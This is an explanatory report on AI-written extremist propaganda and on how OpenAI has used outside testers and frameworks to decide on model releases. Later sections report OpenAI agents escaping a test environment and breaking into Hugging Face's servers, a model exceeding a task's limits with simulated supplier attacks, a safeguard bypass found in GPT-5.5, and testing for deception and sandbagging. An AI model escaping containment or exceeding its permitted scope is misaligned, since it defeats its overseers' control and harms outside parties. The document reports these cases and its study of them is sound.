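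Others soon confirmed that GPT-3 could write propaganda. CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, tested it in 2021 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns and found that the model "easily mimics the writing style of QAnon". A person working with GPT-3 could produce credible messages for a chosen audience within minutes.

The best evidence on whether people believe generated text is the expert survey by Baele, Naserian and Katz, in which academics attributed fake Islamic State paragraphs to the group as often as real ones. The survey also used posts from incel forums, where men blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. Both kinds of fake text scored high on credibility. Even after learning that a language model had written some of the texts, the experts had little confidence in their answers.

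But Baele's team had fine-tuned its model, and the CREST guide concluded that off-the-shelf models could not mass-produce truly convincing extremist prose "in one click". McGuffie and Newhouse had claimed that short prompts and very little experimentation would produce text believable in far-right communities. Baele's team had better evidence because it asked outside readers. Newer models may need less fine-tuning, so the disagreement matters less now.

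General readers seem easier to convince, at least with short texts on familiar subjects. In *Beliefs and Sharing Intentions of Human- and AI-Generated Fake News*, participants in 27 European countries judged headlines about the war in Ukraine and found GPT-4's fake headlines about as credible as those written by people. Headlines contain few of the in-jokes and coded phrases that identify an outsider on an extremist forum.

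Persuasion is harder to study because researchers cannot ethically try to radicalize volunteers. One experiment used articles from a real Russian propaganda site that had started using AI to write them. PsyPost reported that 880 American adults read articles from before or after the change, and that the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they agreed with the articles or how credible they found the site. The range of topics on the site had nearly doubled. Although AI did not make individual articles more persuasive, it seems to have let the propagandists cover more topics without an obvious loss of quality, which fits CTEC's argument about scale.

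*LLMs Can Fuel Extremist Attitudes Using Universal Moral Framings* addresses radicalization more directly. In two studies with 917 Democrats and Republicans in the United States, short arguments written by language models made people more likely to see a political issue as an absolute moral duty. They also increased people's stated willingness to fight and die for the issue, and to justify violence in its defence. The arguments appealed to widely shared concerns about welfare, rights and fairness, so they did not need the niche vocabulary that CTEC had tested. This is the strongest evidence here that AI-written text can move people towards violence, but stating an attitude is very different from joining a violent group.

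Extremists have begun to use generative AI. Baele lists fake neo-Nazi images on Telegram, al-Qaeda posters, synthetic jihadist songs, and software that Islamic State supporters use to transcribe and translate Arabic statements. Users of 4chan's far-right politics board turned LLaMA, a language model from Meta, into an antisemitic chatbot, much as McGuffie and Newhouse had feared someone would do with a copycat of GPT-3. But Baele describes extremist use as "sporadic and disjointed".

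The CREST guide suggests that groups that care about theological quality will not want a machine to write their doctrine, although they might accept it for less important work or when they are short of people. Their supporters are often less careful. *Generation 'Slop Jihad'* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that tracks extremism, describes young people who ignore jihadist groups' requests to use AI responsibly and put attackers into dance videos, football crowds and cartoons. ISD found 150 such videos on TikTok, from 71 accounts, with more than 5.4 million views. They contain less ideological argument than traditional propaganda and more celebration of violence. CTEC had expected synthetic manifestos and forum threads, and its tests covered only text.

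## What OpenAI did with the findings, and how it uses outside testers now

In August 2019, OpenAI said that a partner's finding could plausibly change its plan to release the full GPT-2. CTEC told OpenAI that extremists could misuse the model, but OpenAI still released it in November. OpenAI's published reasoning gives little idea of what kind of finding would have changed the plan.

### The decision to release

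OpenAI put CTEC's result second in a list of five findings when it announced the release. It accepted that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but did not say how much weight it gave this. It offered other reasons for going ahead. It had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse, it thought motivated people could replicate the model anyway, and readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the 774M model's. It also wanted to help researchers detect GPT-2's output and to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

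The evidence on actual misuse came from OpenAI's own monitoring. Solaiman and colleagues divided possible misusers into people with few skills, people with moderate programming skills, and well-resourced groups such as state-backed hackers. OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people who understood little about machine learning, and this talk had declined by May. A few had announced plans, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had written code to carry them out.

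This is decent evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about organised groups that plan in private. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not easily observe such groups and said it relied partly on partners, including CTEC, to help prepare for them. But in its GPT-2 paper, CTEC tested what the model could do and did not investigate whether any extremist group was trying to use it.

### Cornell's scores and marginal risk

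Marginal risk is the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do. Anyone could download the 774M model by November, so OpenAI needed to know how much more harm the 1.5B model would make possible.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain's second survey came close to measuring this. OpenAI generated 300 news stories with each of three model sizes, all from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and other stray text, but nobody picked out the best stories. For each model, 200 respondents each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

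| Model | Mean credibility score | Gain over the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 | |
| 774M | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 | 0.19 |

Each step roughly doubled the number of parameters, but the second raised the score less than a third as much as the first. The 0.19 difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI said the scores made it "more inclined to release" the full model.

CTEC's result could not inform the decision in this way because CTEC had not compared model sizes. It could show that misuse was possible, but not how much the full model would add to it.

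OpenAI's reactions to the two Cornell surveys also show why the comparison mattered. In August, OpenAI had argued for more caution because readers found GPT-2's articles almost as credible as real ones. That finding measured how convincing the text was in absolute terms. Three months later, the same researchers compared model sizes, and OpenAI took the result as a reason to release.

The average may understate what the full model offered a propagandist, who can use only the best texts. Of the 200 respondents for each model, 38 gave the 1.5B model's story one of the top two scores, compared with 28 for the 774M model's. A gap of that size could easily be chance, but Kreps and McCain expected the difference between the averages to become significant in a larger survey. They tested only foreign news, so nobody had measured how much the full model would add for someone fine-tuning it on extremist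 texts.

OpenAI had raised the baseline itself by releasing the 774M model in August. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355M model. A developer that releases a model in small enough steps can find that each one adds little risk, even if together they add a lot.

### Did CTEC's finding have any force?

The release was reasonable given the evidence OpenAI had. Other groups had replicated GPT-2, some developers had released larger models since August, and the 774M model had been public for about three months without any known serious misuse. Withholding the weights for longer would probably have done little to improve safety.

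OpenAI also argued that releasing the model would help with detection. It published a detector that identified the 1.5B model's text with about 95% accuracy. Detectors trained on a large model's output worked well on text from smaller models, but those trained on a small model's output did worse on text from larger ones, so researchers needed samples from the largest model. But they didn't necessarily need its weights, because OpenAI had already published samples from all four sizes in May. The detector was less accurate on short texts, such as the brief comments that worried CTEC. Its accuracy was about 90% for texts of 70 words. OpenAI thought even 95% was too low for anyone to rely on the detector alone.

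CTEC's finding arguably did not oblige OpenAI to change its release plan for GPT-2, because OpenAI had said that findings could change the plan without specifying which ones would. CTEC found that extremists could misuse the model, and OpenAI released it on schedule. Solaiman and colleagues did write that examples of misuse "in the wild" would affect the timing of releases, which suggests that OpenAI was waiting for actual misuse rather than proof that misuse was possible. A study like CTEC's could still inform people working on detection, but it had little chance of delaying the release.

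### Why OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights

In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private, unlike GPT-2's, and sold access through its API. It said that the revenue would help pay for its research, that the models were too large and expensive for most organisations to run, and that an API would let it respond to misuse by restricting access. OpenAI reviewed applications before they went live, asking how open-ended they were and who would use them. It listed radicalization among the uses for which it would end a customer's access.

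There is no public evidence that CTEC's work led OpenAI to choose an API. OpenAI named Middlebury only as an early user and academic partner, and it gave disinformation as its example when it explained its earlier concerns about GPT-2. It had also launched the API three months before CTEC published its GPT-3 study. CTEC may have had some influence in private, but cost and revenue are probably enough to explain the decision.

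In a report by Solaiman and colleagues a year earlier, OpenAI had warned that someone would eventually build a public API for producing text at scale, and that an easy interface would let unskilled people misuse a model. OpenAI's own API had an easy interface, so its safety depended on OpenAI approving the right customers and noticing when they misused it.

### What misusers turned out to do

By 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI admitted that many of them had misused the model in ways it had not expected. It had designed its rules and detection systems around the risks its research had stressed, such as misleading political content, but the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had been slow to deal with some cases because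 it had no clear policy on them.

OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's output, because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand. A pilot study of longer outputs suggested that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to think short posts that amplify misleading content might be the greater risk. CTEC had given a similar warning in 2019 about comments in online conversations.

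Tests before release can show what a model can do, but they are much worse at predicting which uses people will find worth the effort. For example, someone selling dubious medicine has an obvious financial reason to automate spam, while an extremist group may have no comparable reason to automate its manifestos.

The review is not a fair test of CTEC's forecast, however, because OpenAI gave examples of misuse rather than counts and could report only what it had caught. Extremists whom OpenAI had turned away, or who used another model, would not appear in it. The best lesson is probably that forecasters should expect surprises and developers should keep enough staff and flexible enough rules to deal with them.

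### Who tests OpenAI's models now

OpenAI now relies heavily on organisations that specialise in evaluating AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it named the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and said that outside assessors had early access to its o3 model. METR's work includes estimating how long a task AI agents can complete, and Apollo looks for deception and deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* also invited individual researchers to apply to test new models before release.

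OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside assessment. Some organisations run their own tests on early versions of a model, some review OpenAI's methods, and subject-matter experts try the model on realistic tasks and answer surveys about how it performed.

CTEC would fit best among the subject experts. OpenAI's main example is a panel that worked through biological scenarios with a version of the model that never refused a request. The panelists scored how much the model would help experts like themselves compared with novices. The question they addressed is much closer to marginal risk than the one CTEC answered, and answering it still makes good use of specialist knowledge.

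OpenAI used reviewers differently for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. It wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by fine-tuning it. OpenAI did the fine-tuning itself and asked outsiders to criticise its methods, because few other organisations had the equipment and expertise for such large experiments. CTEC had needed only a modest rented machine in 2019. OpenAI published which of the gpt-oss reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, but it gave no such account of how it had weighed CTEC's findings.

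OpenAI often gives outside testers access to more than the public version of a model. Those studying cyber and biological risks have used versions with and without safeguards. METR and Apollo have been able to read models' reasoning in OpenAI evaluations since GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors regardless of their results, and that some decline.

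Testers with deep access need good security. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a misconfigured test environment at Irregular, one of its cybersecurity partners, had let models reach the public internet. A small centre like CTEC might struggle to meet today's security requirements.

The length of testing varies, and OpenAI did not promise a minimum in its 2025 statement. OpenAI reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside testers had versions of GPT-4o for "several months before deployment". The gpt-oss review took several weeks.

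### What testers may publish

Outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Under its standard agreement in 2019, OpenAI could refuse consent to publish only on safety grounds. The contract excerpts it released in 2025 require its written approval before publication and contain no such limit. They also treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

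Under one contract excerpt, researchers don't need approval to publish results from models that are already public. They could repeat a test after a model's release and publish the results, but too late to affect the decision to release it.

METR disclosed these conditions in its report on GPT-5. It said that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report, and that this was not true of any other report on METR's website. The disclosure helps readers judge the report, but it does not show whether OpenAI asked for changes.

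Communication with METR also came up in a dispute over three dismissals in October 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", saying they had violated policies on sensitive information.

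Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details. There is too little public evidence to tell who is right. Either way, outside evaluators depend on employees to explain what they are evaluating, and employees may now be more careful about what they share. The three researchers also urged OpenAI to keep a promise to let third-party safety monitors work inside the company.

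### Whether a finding can stop a release

No outside tester can veto a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for the most severe risks, OpenAI decides whether a model needs independent evaluation and arranges it "when available and feasible". An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. OpenAI (2025) also said that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a major release until safety concerns were resolved.

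An outside finding can still matter if it helps show that a model has reached one of the framework's danger thresholds. A model with "High" capability in a tracked area needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from its own tests and "expert assessments" that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. The opening summary of its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) does not identify the experts. After this and the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This case shows that safety findings can slow OpenAI down, but not that an outsider's finding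 alone would have done so.

The pause was short. Less than four weeks after its warning, OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its account of the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI released the model even though, as Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports, the UK institute found that it would sometimes go beyond a task's stated limits, including by carrying out simulated attacks on software suppliers.

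GPT-5.5 is a better example of an outside finding that made a difference. The UK institute found a way past the model's safeguards against cyber misuse, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before release. But the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to take OpenAI's word that the fix worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) criticized the lack of proper testing.

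### Persuasion and the law

A finding like CTEC's would now be difficult to bring into this process. OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories in the first version of the framework. The April 2025 revision removed it and did not include it among the less developed risks that OpenAI still studies under the framework. OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026, when it announced plans to revise it.

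To qualify for tracking, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit these criteria but did not go through them one by one. AI-written extremist propaganda would probably fail several. It works slowly, researchers have no good way to measure how many people it radicalizes, and even a very deadly attack by someone it influenced would usually kill far fewer than a thousand people.

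OpenAI also deals with persuasion by prohibiting the use of its products to manipulate political views and by investigating influence operations. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. CTEC had used fine-tuning to turn GPT-2 into a propaganda tool. The revised framework still covers major changes, however, such as publishing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it.

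Legal requirements have since led OpenAI to address part of the subject again. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, but does not mention extremist recruitment. It also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

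But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Its experience with GPT-3 gives some support for this, but monitoring works only while OpenAI controls access. For a model like gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, testing before release may be the only chance to find the problem.

Current law does not give outside assessors a veto either. California requires developers to publish a report before deployment that includes the role of any third-party evaluators, according to the website TensorFeed. It does not require developers to commission outside testing. The EU's code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily, generally calls for independent evaluation of the most capable models, with exceptions such as when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. In its framework, OpenAI says only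 that it "may" seek input from external experts.
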